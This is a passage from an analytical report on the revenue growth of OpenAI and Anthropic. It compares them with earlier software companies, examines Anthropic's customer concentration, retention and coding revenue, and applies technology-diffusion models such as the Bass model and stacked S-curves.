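The nine-month entries divide revenue for January to September 2026 by revenue for all of 2025, so they will rise when the fourth quarter is added. If OpenAI takes in $12.5 billion in that quarter, its ratio will rise from 1.7 to 2.7. Anthropic's last entry compares the twelve months to September 2026 with the twelve months to March.

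The gap between the AI companies and earlier software companies is larger when they are compared at the same age than at the same revenue. Three years after release, OpenAI and Anthropic had about a hundred times as much revenue as Slack or Snowflake had at that point. But this partly reflects how much money the labs had raised and how many people were already online. Comparing growth from the same revenue is a stricter test, because a company with $4 billion of revenue has already established demand for its product, whatever its age.

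At around half a billion dollars of revenue, Anthropic grew almost three times as fast as Zoom did in the pandemic year. The next column, which compares the companies at a few billion dollars, is more informative. Most of the older businesses had slowed to 1.3- or 1.4-fold growth a year by then, and the fastest, Google, was just short of doubling, while OpenAI grew 3.5-fold. Battelle (2025) makes a similar comparison with Facebook, whose revenue the year before it went public was $3.7 billion, the same as OpenAI's in 2024. Facebook took five years to pass $26 billion, and OpenAI should take two.

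A single year of fast growth can be misleading, as Zoom's row shows. Its revenue more than quadrupled in one year and kept growing the next, but then growth almost stopped. Gilead, Cheniere and Moderna had similar spurts that ended when a shortage, an epidemic or a price spike passed. OpenAI's growth has already lasted longer than these spurts. Its revenue more than tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, with no outside emergency to explain it.

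*Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026), a Morgan Stanley study of US public companies from 1950 to 2024, has a much larger sample. For companies that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in 2024 dollars, it calculates growth over every five-year period, which gives nearly 18,900 periods from 2,229 companies. Growth averaged 7% a year before adjusting for inflation, and only about one company in a thousand grew by 55% to 60% a year. The top category on the study's chart is anything above 60%.

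OpenAI started in that size class in 2024, and Anthropic in 2025. Both would land in the top category even if their revenue grew no further. If OpenAI's revenue stays at $50 billion a year until 2029, it will have grown by an average of 68% a year over five years. If Anthropic's stays at $81 billion until 2030, the average will be 78%. Each would miss the top category only if its revenue fell below about $39 billion for OpenAI or $48 billion for Anthropic.

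### Do the objections narrow the gap?

The raw comparison is unfair because the labs have higher computing costs than older software companies did and operate in a larger economy. Adjusting for these differences can cut the labs' lead in revenue by half or more, but it barely changes their lead in growth. Choosing the luckier of the two labs exaggerates growth more than any other factor.

**The AI companies are in the comparison because they succeeded.** Most of their rivals are much smaller. According to Epoch AI, every other company devoted to developing models had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. A revenue forecast for a typical AI start-up based on Anthropic's growth would be far too high.

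But Google, Zoom and Snowflake are in the table for the same reason. They are the fastest-growing of many thousands of software and internet companies founded over several decades, while only a handful of companies have ever tried to build leading AI models. The best result from a large group should normally beat the best from a small one, so selection should favor the older companies.

The objection is stronger for Anthropic alone, since some of its growth came at OpenAI's expense. The two labs' combined revenue rose from $4.1 billion in 2024 to $17.7 billion in 2025, a multiple of 4.3, compared with 12 for Anthropic alone. The combined multiple is still more than twice Google's 1.9 and AWS's 1.7 starting from similar revenue. Including the smaller developers would barely change the total, because they earn so little.

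**The labs sell through cloud platforms that others built.** Salesforce had to run its own data centers and persuade companies that renting software over the internet was safe, whereas Anthropic can sell Claude to a bank through the bank's existing Amazon cloud account. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud platforms.

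At most, the effect would be to cut Anthropic's revenue growth from thirteenfold to about sevenfold. That estimate assumes none of those customers would have bought Claude any other way, so it removes 45% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026 and leaves the 2025 figure unchanged. The true effect must be far smaller, because many of these customers would have bought from Anthropic directly, and some of the 2025 revenue also came through the marketplaces.

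Snowflake helps estimate how much the clouds add to growth, since its product runs on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and it also sells through their marketplaces. Its revenue grew 2.1-fold in a year from about half a billion dollars, compared with 1.5-fold for Salesforce. If the clouds explain all of that difference, they raised Snowflake's growth multiple by a factor of about 1.4. Anthropic's multiple from a similar size was eight times Salesforce's. The clouds have also held Anthropic back at times. According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), it has asked for more computing than they were willing to supply.

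Frontier AI companies charge by use, so a customer that pays per token can double its bill in a week without talking to a salesperson. A customer with a seat-based contract has to hire more people or buy another product before it pays much more.

Anthropic's subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Its total revenue in the same months of 2025, including usage, was $2.5 billion. Even if all of that earlier revenue had come from subscriptions, subscription revenue would have grown at least 2.7-fold.

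Usage pricing probably explains some of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why both outgrew AWS. About three-quarters of OpenAI's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions in the autumn of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and its total revenue still grew 3.5-fold that year. AWS and Snowflake have always charged by use and never grew this fast at a comparable size.

**AI companies have high computing costs.** Software companies used to keep 70 to 80 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying the direct costs of serving customers. AI companies keep much less. In a report written before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook estimated the company's gross margin at about 44% for the second quarter of 2026. At that margin, Anthropic's $35.3 billion of revenue over the year to September would leave about $15.5 billion. A software company with a 77% margin, roughly Salesforce's,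 would need only about $20 billion of revenue to keep the same amount.

This correction reduces Anthropic's size by more than 40%, but it is small when measured in months of growth. A company growing tenfold a year makes up a 43% reduction in about three months, and one growing at OpenAI's pace of 3.2-fold a year does so in about six.

Anthropic's growth looks even faster after subtracting computing costs. According to Sacra, the company spent $4.4 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, or 1.7 times its revenue. A year later it spent $18.8 billion, or 57% of revenue. Revenue minus this spending rose from -$1.8 billion to $14.4 billion. The spending includes training new models, so it overstates the cost of serving customers.

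The serious form of this objection is that investors' money lets a company sell a service for less than it costs, which raises sales above what it could achieve if it had to cover its costs. Anthropic's early growth probably benefited from this. Its surge in 2026 is harder to explain this way, because its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and donations, rose from -13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second, just as revenue was growing fastest. It slipped to 15% in the third, as Nolan reports. OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss, by contrast, was larger than its revenue, and nobody knows how much of that revenue it would keep if its prices covered all its costs.

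**The economy is larger.** A billion dollars in revenue was a bigger achievement in 2003 than it is now, so Epoch AI suggests measuring revenue milestones as a share of economic output. Before adjusting for inflation, US output in 2025 was about 2.7 times its 2003 level. It was only about 1.3 times its 2021 level, so the adjustment is smaller for Zoom and Snowflake, which passed $1 billion around then.

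This adjustment changes the comparison with Google the most. Google's revenue of $1.5 billion in its third year of AdWords becomes $3.9 billion when scaled up by 2.7. Anthropic's third-year revenue of $8.9 billion is then 2.3 times Google's, down from 6.1 times, and OpenAI's is 3.3 times Google's. Google at that age comes closer to the labs than any other earlier software or internet company in the table.

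But a larger economy hardly affects yearly growth, because output rises only about 5% a year in current dollars. Google's revenue grew 2.2-fold in the year after that third year, and Anthropic's twelve-month revenue grew by the same multiple between March and June 2026.

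## Which customers and products account for the growth?

Most of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that were already using Claude a year earlier. They now pay about nine times as much as they did then, even though tokens have become cheaper. OpenAI's growth has shifted from individual ChatGPT subscribers to companies. Coding is the largest use of Anthropic's products that outsiders can quantify, but they can trace only about a fifth to a third of its revenue to coding from the available figures.

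### Customers, use and price

Revenue from usage is the number of customers, times the tokens each one uses, times the price per token. If a lab doubles its customers, each uses three times as many tokens, and the price halves, revenue triples (2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3).

The table compares some of these factors at Anthropic in the autumns of 2025 and 2026. The revenue figures come from Rijo, the customer counts from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and the 2026 prices from Sacra. Prices are per million tokens of input, the text the model reads.

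| Measure | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $1.38 billion | $16.96 billion | 12.3 |
| Customers worth at least $100,000 over the past year | 950 | 11,900 | 12.5 |
| Price of Sonnet, the mid-range model | $3 | $2 | 0.67 |
| Price of Opus, the larger model | $15 | $4 | 0.27 |

List prices fell, so use must have grown faster than revenue unless customers moved to more expensive models. Some could have moved to Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells for long and difficult projects at $10 per million input tokens, five times Sonnet's price. Anthropic doesn't publish the average price that customers pay. If that average fell by a third, as Sonnet's price did, a 12.3-fold rise in revenue would have required an 18-fold rise in token use.

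The number of large Anthropic customers grew about as much as revenue, but the revenue growth didn't necessarily all come from new customers. An existing customer that raised its yearly spending from $30,000 to $270,000 would also have joined this group.

### Existing customers and new ones

Net revenue retention helps separate growth in existing customers' spending from revenue added by new customers. It is what a group of existing customers pays now, as a percentage of what the same group paid a year earlier. If 100 customers paid $1 million last year, and those who stayed pay $1.3 million this year, retention is 130%. Customers who left count as paying zero, and new customers are excluded.

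Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%. Snowflake, which also charges by use, peaked at 178%. In June 2026, PitchBook had estimated Anthropic's retention at 140%, or 170% at most. At 140%, customers from a year earlier would have supplied about 11% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and nearly all of its growth would have come from new customers.

The 900% excludes individuals on Anthropic's Pro and Max plans, according to GeekPark's analysis of the prospectus, *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026). Anthropic says it excludes them because fixed-price subscriptions can't show whether customers are using more or less. The prospectus doesn't separate individual from company plans in its subscription revenue, so the next table splits the $15.6 billion increase in quarterly revenue under two extreme assumptions. Both splits rely on the further assumption that subscriptions made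 up 17% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, as they did in the whole year.

| Source of the increase | If companies bought every subscription | If individuals bought every subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Existing business customers | $11.1 billion (71%) | $9.2 billion (59%) |
| New business customers | $4.5 billion (29%) | $3.0 billion (19%) |
| Individual subscribers | none | $3.4 billion (22%) |

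The actual shares fall between those in the table's columns, with existing business customers supplying roughly 60% to 70% of the growth and new ones 20% to 30%. This calculation assumes that the retention figure is based on the same two quarters. If it is based on whole years, the share from existing business customers is three or four percentage points lower.

Customers count as "existing" here even if they had barely started spending, though. A bank that spent $500 on a trial in September 2025 and gave Claude to its whole engineering department in January would count as an existing customer whose spending rose sharply. There were probably many such customers, because half of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2025 came in the last three months. Much of the 900% therefore reflects customers moving from trials to regular use, which each customer can do only once.

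According to GeekPark's account of the filing, these customers usually arrive after a software developer or other professional starts using Claude alone and then persuades an employer to adopt it. The company's bill can then grow even if it adds no staff. An analyst told Morningstar that customers are deploying more agents, which complete more steps and use more tokens per task.

### How concentrated is the revenue?

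More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 2026, up from about 20 customers at the end of 2023. According to Sacra, these large customers accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid about $230 each on average, slightly less than the price of a year on the $20-a-month plan.

Even among the large customers, a few probably pay most of the money. More than 1,900 of them each brought in over $1 million, and about 250 of those brought in over $10 million. Anthropic doesn't say how much revenue comes from each tier, but we can estimate it from the counts. The number of customers falls by a factor of six to eight each time the threshold rises tenfold. If it falls at the same rate between thresholds, customers in the $100,000 to $1 million tier average about $280,000, and those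 in the next tier about $2.7 million. The rest of the $26.1 billion comes from the top tier.

| Revenue per customer over twelve months | Number of customers | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Over $10 million | about 250 | $19 billion (estimate) |
| $1 million to $10 million | about 1,650 | $4.4 billion (estimate) |
| $100,000 to $1 million | about 10,000 | $2.8 billion (estimate) |
| Under $100,000 | about 40 million | $9.2 billion |

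By this estimate, about 250 customers supply more than half of Anthropic's revenue. If the averages for the two middle tiers were twice as high, the top tier would still supply a third of revenue.

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 but only 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. Their falling share may help explain why growth slowed in the third quarter. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calls the cause of that slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances.

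If the share was 29% in both of the first two quarters, the five largest customers paid about $3.4 billion in the second quarter and $3.6 billion in the third, an increase of only 6%. Everyone else's spending rose by 64%, from $8.2 billion to $13.4 billion. The percentages are rounded, and the share may have differed between the first two quarters, so the five largest customers' spending could have been flat or risen by as much as 15%, still far less than the increase among other customers. That fits reports that Meta and Microsoft were relying more on their own tools, and Ramp's finding that spending by its top 1% of AI buyers peaked in July.

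### Consumption and subscriptions

In the first nine months of 2026, customers paid Anthropic $26.3 billion for consumption (79% of revenue) and $6.9 billion for subscriptions (21%). GeekPark breaks down revenue the same way for 2025 and the first half of 2026, so subtracting the first-half figures from the nine-month figures gives the third quarter.

| Period | Consumption ($ billion) | Subscriptions ($ billion) | Subscriptions' share |
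|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 17% |
| First half of 2026 | 13.1 | 3.2 | 20% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 13.2 | 3.7 | 22% |

Consumption accounts for most of the added revenue, but subscription revenue has grown faster. Subscriptions brought in almost nine times as much in nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025, while consumption brought in seven times as much.

The division between subscription and consumption revenue does not match the division between Claude's apps and the API. On Anthropic's standard Enterprise plan, a company pays $20 a month per seat, plus API rates for whatever its staff use. If a programmer's bill for the month is $500, $20 is subscription revenue and $480 is consumption revenue. When an individual pays $200 a month for the largest Max plan, the full amount is subscription revenue, however heavily they use it.

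Individuals therefore supplied less than 22% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and perhaps much less, since the 22% also includes company seats. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many people subscribe. It records the computing that free users consume as a sales and marketing cost, which makes sense if they are valuable mainly because they persuade their employers to buy.

Cloud marketplaces don't explain the 2026 surge. GeekPark reports that their share of Anthropic's revenue rose from about 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, but only to 48% in the first half of 2026. Sales through the marketplaces grew about 17-fold in 2025, compared with ninefold for direct sales, but in 2026 the two grew at almost the same pace.

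### OpenAI's move toward business customers

OpenAI, by contrast, got about three-quarters of its revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions in the autumn of 2025. A year later, more than half of its revenue came from business customers.

These two facts divide the revenue in different ways, so the change was smaller than it sounds. A company that buys ChatGPT seats for its staff is both a subscriber and a business customer. At one extreme, if no companies were among the subscribers at the end of 2025, business revenue would have been a quarter of $21 billion, or about $5 billion. It would since have grown about fivefold to at least $25 billion, while consumer revenue grew by no more than 60%. If companies held some of those subscriptions, business revenue started higher and grew by less. But it must still have supplied more than half of the growth for its share to rise from under half to over half.

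Much of this happened in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's total run rate was probably about $33 billion at the start of July, judging by its revenue in the quarters before and after, and nearly $50 billion at the end of September. OpenAI said that its enterprise run rate doubled in that time. If the enterprise run rate was $25 billion at the end of the quarter, it had grown by $12.5 billion, about three-quarters of the company's growth. Consumers and advertisers together added the other $4 billion or so.

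Advertising is OpenAI's newest source of income. In early 2026, the company began testing ads for people who use ChatGPT free or on the cheap Go plan. How much revenue the ads bring in is unclear. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, according to Sacra, so each dollar of yearly ad revenue per user would add about $1 billion, or 2% of OpenAI's run rate. Anthropic has no advertising business, as Rijo notes, and has promised to keep Claude free of ads.

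### How much of the revenue is coding?

Neither lab reports its total coding revenue. In February 2026, Claude Code had a run rate of $2.5 billion, 18% of Anthropic's $14 billion. That figure leaves out programmers who use Claude through another company's tool. Cursor, the largest such tool, had a run rate of $2 billion at the time and was spending about $1.20 for every dollar it earned, or $2.4 billion a year. If all of that spending had gone to Anthropic, coding would have accounted for $4.9 billion of Anthropic's run rate, or 35%.

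Cursor also bought models from OpenAI and paid for other computing, so 35% is too high for those two products. But the figure also leaves out GitHub Copilot, Replit and the many companies whose engineers connect to the API directly. Coding could well be half of Anthropic's revenue, but no published figure shows this.

The share was smaller at OpenAI in early 2026. Codex had a run rate of about $1 billion in January, and OpenAI reportedly expected at least another $1 billion a year from Cursor. Together these made up about 10% of OpenAI's run rate at the time. The share has probably risen, because so much of OpenAI's growth since then has come from businesses.

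Coding also ranks first in surveys of buyers, though with a smaller share of the total. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that companies spent $4 billion on AI coding tools in 2025. That was 55% of their spending on AI tools for particular departments, but only 11% of the $37 billion they spent on generative AI in total. The remaining $33 billion includes direct purchases of tokens, some of which were also used for programming.

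### The heaviest users

In the third quarter of 2026, Claude Enterprise users who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, according to GeekPark's article on Anthropic's filing. The top 5% of those who did use it cost about 20 times that, or up to $1,500 a month. The 20-fold figure is widely repeated, including in GeekPark's own summary, as if it applied to all Claude Code users.

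So the figure compares the heaviest users of one product with the average user of the others. The average Claude Code user could be much closer to the rest. If the top 5% spend $1,500 a month and the other 95% spend $150, the average is about $220, only three times the average for people who don't use Claude Code. Comparing the top 5% of both groups would be fairer, but the filing doesn't include the data needed to do that.

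The comparison still helps explain where the revenue comes from. Each of these heavy users spends 20 times as much as a colleague who never opens Claude Code, so five of them spend as much as 100 such colleagues. A lab can therefore increase revenue quickly by gaining a few more people who run agents all day, even if its total number of users barely changes.

### Legal, financial and other office work

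Plenty of evidence indicates that AI is spreading to other office work, but little of it is in dollars. Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for people who don't program, in January 2026. Its adoption outpaced that of Claude Code at the same point after release, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. But Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion when Cowork came out and well under $2 billion when Claude Code did, so Cowork had far more existing customers to reach.

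AI companies also earn less per person from office staff. Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. If each employee used $75 worth a month, and many surely use less, the firm would pay about $420 million a year, or half a percent of Anthropic's run rate in October.

In finance, PwC, another accounting firm, reports that it cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. This shows what a customer might pay for, but not how many do. The legal evidence concerns competition for existing spending. Sacra, citing Forbes, writes that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product. Customer support is harder to see in the labs' figures because companies typically build support bots on the API, where their usage looks like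 any other. Menlo estimates that customer service tools took about 9% of departmental AI spending in 2025, a sixth of what coding took.

The gap may exist partly because programmers can check an agent's work by running tests, while a lawyer or an analyst has to read it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Bain, a consulting firm, surveyed nearly 1,000 companies about their AI investments and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Office work could still account for a large part of Anthropic's revenue, but the company's filing doesn't show that it does.

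### What the price cuts imply about use

Price cuts saved Anthropic's customers $600 million in the third quarter of 2026, a little over 3% of what the same usage would have cost at the old prices. Usage therefore grew only slightly faster than revenue that quarter. Anthropic might not have earned the full $600 million without the cuts, because lower token prices probably encouraged some of that usage.

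A 3% reduction seems small if the labs cut their API prices roughly in half, as reported. Halving every price for the whole quarter would have cost Anthropic almost $17 billion at the same level of use, rather than $600 million. Both figures can be correct only if the lower prices applied to about 7% of sales, either because they covered few models or because they began late in the quarter. If they began late, most of their effect will fall in the fourth quarter.

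Customers care more about the cost of a finished task than about the price of a token. Anthropic says in its filing that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with its predecessor, Opus 5. A customer who switches therefore has to run about two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same revenue.

Such changes quickly affect most of Anthropic's revenue. More than 80% of it comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Azhar takes this as a sign that new models drive growth. But some of that 80% must come from customers moving existing work to the newest model, which adds no revenue and can reduce it if the new model is cheaper.

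Because customers switch quickly, a disappointing release can also hurt Anthropic's revenue. Mowshowitz blames the weak third quarter partly on the poor reception of several Opus models, just as OpenAI's Astra was impressing people, and partly on problems with how Fable retains customers' data. In October, Anthropic's run rate rose 14% despite the lower prices, so usage grew faster than revenue.

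## What growth would theories of technology diffusion lead us to expect?

Economists' standard model of diffusion, or how a technology spreads among its possible users, implies growth much slower than 4 to 7 times a year, except for the newest products. With parameters typical of past products, the number of customers roughly doubles in the year after 5% of the market has adopted the product, and grows by 40% in the year after 25% has adopted it. Revenue can grow faster than this if each customer spends more or if better technology keeps opening new markets.

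### Why new technologies spread slowly

Much of the research on diffusion goes back to hybrid corn, a kind of seed that gave American farmers bigger harvests from the 1930s on. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches plotted its share of each state's corn land over time. As Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) show in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, each state's curve was roughly S-shaped, with growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as the market fills. Farmers in Iowa switched within a few years, while those in Alabama started about a decade later. Griliches found that farmers switched faster where the new seed raised their profits more.

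Economists explain the S shape in two main ways. In epidemic models, people adopt after learning from others who already have. Adoption starts slowly because there are few users to learn from, and slows at the end because few people are left to persuade. The sociologist Everett Rogers popularized this view in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. In rank models, each buyer adopts once the technology is good or cheap enough for its needs. As the technology steadily improves, a few keen buyers adopt first, then the many in the middle, then the stragglers.

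A better AI model increases sales almost at once if buyers are waiting for one that can do their work, but it helps much less if they are waiting to learn from their neighbors.

Even a convinced buyer may have to reorganize before benefiting from a technology. The economic historian Paul David studied this in factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor, kept the shafts and gained little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* recounts that the effect of electric generators did not appear in the productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station.

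The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a related delay, which they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company spends $1 million on AI and $5 million of staff time on retraining and new procedures. Its sales don't rise that year, so its measured productivity falls. Productivity rises later, once the new procedures work.

This delays the customer's benefits more than the AI company's revenue, because the customer pays the $1 million in the first year. Fast revenue growth and flat productivity can therefore coexist for some time. But if the benefits never arrive, the customer will eventually stop paying.

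### How long adoption has taken

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that countries have adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, based on data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Fink and colleagues updated the work with 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) |
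|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Newer technologies have clearly arrived sooner, but some of the decline in lags is unavoidable in this kind of data, because nobody can yet observe a 40-year lag for a technology from 2009. The 4G figures also count everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. Solar power, which dates from 1954, is an exception to the trend, with an average lag of 56 years, longer than the telephone's.

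These lags measure how long a technology takes to reach a country, but an online AI model can reach almost everywhere on the day of its release. To estimate growth rates, we need to know how fast use increases after a technology arrives. *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (Greene, Gidden and colleagues, 2026) fitted S-curves to 1,750 national histories of 112 technologies. The median technology took 27.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. In the paper's trend, that time falls from 44 years for a technology that reached the market in 1743 to 7.2 years for one that reached it in 2011.

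We can convert these durations into yearly growth multiples. On the logistic curve that Greene and colleagues used, percentage growth is fastest at the start, and the highest yearly multiple is e^(4.39/D), where D is the number of years adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90%. This maximum is 1.17 for the median technology and 1.84 for one from 2011. For adoption to quadruple in a year, D would have to be no more than about three years.

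In their data, small, cheap and standardized technologies spread faster than large, complex or customized ones, and AI has some of the traits of the faster group. But no combination of traits that they tried explained more than 32% of the variation in speed, so a technology could still spread much faster than average. The data also leave out technologies that failed to catch on, so even these slow averages somewhat overstate how fast technologies typically spread.

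### The Bass model

In 1969, the marketing scholar Frank Bass published what is now the most widely used formula for forecasting adoption. It assumes that some people buy a product regardless of what others do, and that the rest imitate earlier buyers.

Let F be the share of the market that has already adopted. Each year, someone who hasn't adopted does so at the rate p + qF, where p measures independent adoption and q measures imitation. Non-adopters make up a share 1 − F of the market, so F rises at the rate (p + qF)(1 − F). Dividing by F gives the growth rate of the number of adopters:

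growth rate = (p/F + q)(1 − F)

Both parts of the formula shrink as F rises. Independent buyers add proportionally less to a growing customer base, and fewer people are left to join it.

*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch* (Albers, 2004) gives the main result of that meta-analysis as p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. At 10% adoption, these values give an instantaneous growth rate of (0.03/0.1 + 0.38) × 0.9 = 0.61 per year. The rate falls as the market fills, so the number of adopters multiplies by 1.7 over the next year, rather than by e^0.61, or about 1.8.

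| Share that has adopted | Time since launch | Multiple if the current rate lasted a year | Actual multiple over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 months | 28 | 5.0 |
| 2% | 7 months | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 1.3 years | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 2.3 years | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 4.2 years | 1.45 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 6.6 years | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With typical parameter values, the number of adopters quadruples over the next year only if less than about 1.4% of the market has already adopted, and grows sevenfold only if less than about 0.6% has. A typical product passes both levels within half a year of launch.

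Unusually strong imitation could produce the same fourfold growth later. For adoption to go from 10% to 40% in one year, the imitation coefficient q would have to be about 1.6, more than four times its typical value. Adoption couldn't quadruple again after that, because four times 40% is more than the whole market.

The result depends heavily on what counts as the market. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, according to Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*. If F is 40%, the Bass model gives a multiple of 1.3 for the following year. If F is the share of work hours, the multiple is between 2.4 and 8.5. The model describes people imitating one another, so applying it to hours is a stretch. Still, the calculation shows why people can disagree about whether AI adoption is nearly half complete or has barely begun.

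Fitting the model to early AI data doesn't solve this. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) found in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* that such fits tend to underestimate the market's final size. The estimated ceiling usually sits close to the latest observation, as Albers explains, and rises as new data come in. An analyst who refitted the curve to AI adoption every year could therefore conclude each time that the market was nearly full.

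### From customers to revenue

The Bass model leaves out several things that matter for an AI company's revenue. It assumes that the size of the market is fixed, that each customer either adopts or doesn't, and that nobody buys twice (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, 2007, *The Bass Model*). These assumptions are reasonable for a household's first refrigerator, but less so for a service that customers pay for every month.

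To get from adopters to revenue, we can write

revenue = possible customers × share that has adopted × spending per customer

If adoption rises from 10% to 17% in a market of fixed size, the number of customers grows 1.7-fold. Spending per customer then has to rise about 2.4-fold for revenue to quadruple, and about fourfold for revenue to grow sevenfold.

The shape of the revenue curve also depends on how customers pay. A refrigerator maker earns money from new adopters, so its sales peak when about half the market has bought and then fall until replacements begin, while a subscription business earns money from all current subscribers, so its revenue levels off at the top of the S-curve.

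Spending per customer can keep growing even after every potential customer has adopted a technology. A household that installed electricity for its lights could later add a refrigerator and a washing machine. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies do not follow the logistic S-curve once the data include how intensively people use them. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have narrowed the gap with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies but have fallen further behind in how much they use them.

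A count of adopters leaves out growth in spending by existing customers, which is large for AI companies. Anthropic's existing business customers pay about nine times what they paid a year earlier.

### Stacked S-curves

The assumption of a fixed market size may also fail for AI. A model that can fix software has a different set of buyers from one that can only draft emails. If each new level of capability starts its own S-curve, total revenue can keep growing exponentially even as each market fills up.

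Suppose a new market opens every T years, and each is g times as large as the one before. Let S(t) be revenue from the original market t years after it opened. Total revenue is

R(t) = S(t) + g·S(t − T) + g²·S(t − 2T) + …

T years later, each market after the first has reached the point on its curve where the previous market was, but is g times as large. So R(t + T) = g·R(t) + S(t + T), where the last term is revenue from the original market, which soon becomes a tiny part of the total. From then on, total revenue grows g-fold every T years, whatever the shape of the individual curves.

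For example, suppose a new market opens each year for five years, and the successive markets are worth $1 billion, $4 billion, $16 billion, $64 billion and $256 billion a year when full. Each market fills according to the Bass model with typical parameter values.

| End of year | Total run rate ($ billion) | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | |
| 2 | 0.23 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
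| 4 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 18 | 4.1 |
| 6, no new market | 37 | 2.0 |
| 7, no new market | 61 | 1.7 |
| 8, no new market | 91 | 1.5 |

Growth settles near fourfold a year while new markets keep opening, then halves in the first year that none opens. Revenue can still rise a long way because the largest markets are also the newest. The five markets together are worth $341 billion when full, almost 19 times the run rate at the end of year five. Epoch AI similarly expects the real industry's revenue to keep growing for a while from diffusion alone, even if models stopped improving.

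For revenue to keep growing by the same multiple, each new market must be larger than the last. If every market were the same size, g would be 1, and revenue would rise by a fixed number of dollars every T years. Its growth multiple would then shrink toward 1 despite steady technical progress. New markets must also add spending, not just move customers' existing work to a better model.

The time between one market opening and the next, which the example assumes is one year, matters as much as the markets' size. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* reads the skeptical case about AI as implying that each round of progress has to wait until the previous one is widely used, because developers need experience from real workplaces. With typical Bass values, a market takes 6.6 years to become half full. If the next market opened only then, revenue would grow only 24% a year even if each market were four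 times as large as the last.

Stacked S-curves can explain how exponential growth lasts for a long time, but they don't predict it. An analyst can split almost any rising line into S-curves after the fact. To forecast with them, the analyst has to identify the next market, its size and when it will open before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI suggests two candidates, large software projects and office work beyond coding, but doesn't claim to know when models will be good enough for either.

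### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument for slow diffusion comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They separate four stages:

1. **Invention.** Researchers develop a new capability, such as a language model that can write code.
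2. **Products.** Companies turn it into something useful, such as a code editor.
3. **Early adoption.** Individuals learn to use the product, for instance to build simple apps.
4. **Adaptation.** Organizations, laws and whole industries change to take advantage of it.

Each stage can only go so fast, and better models mainly speed up the first. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious. They also argue that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not bottlenecks, because earlier software had already made those parts efficient.

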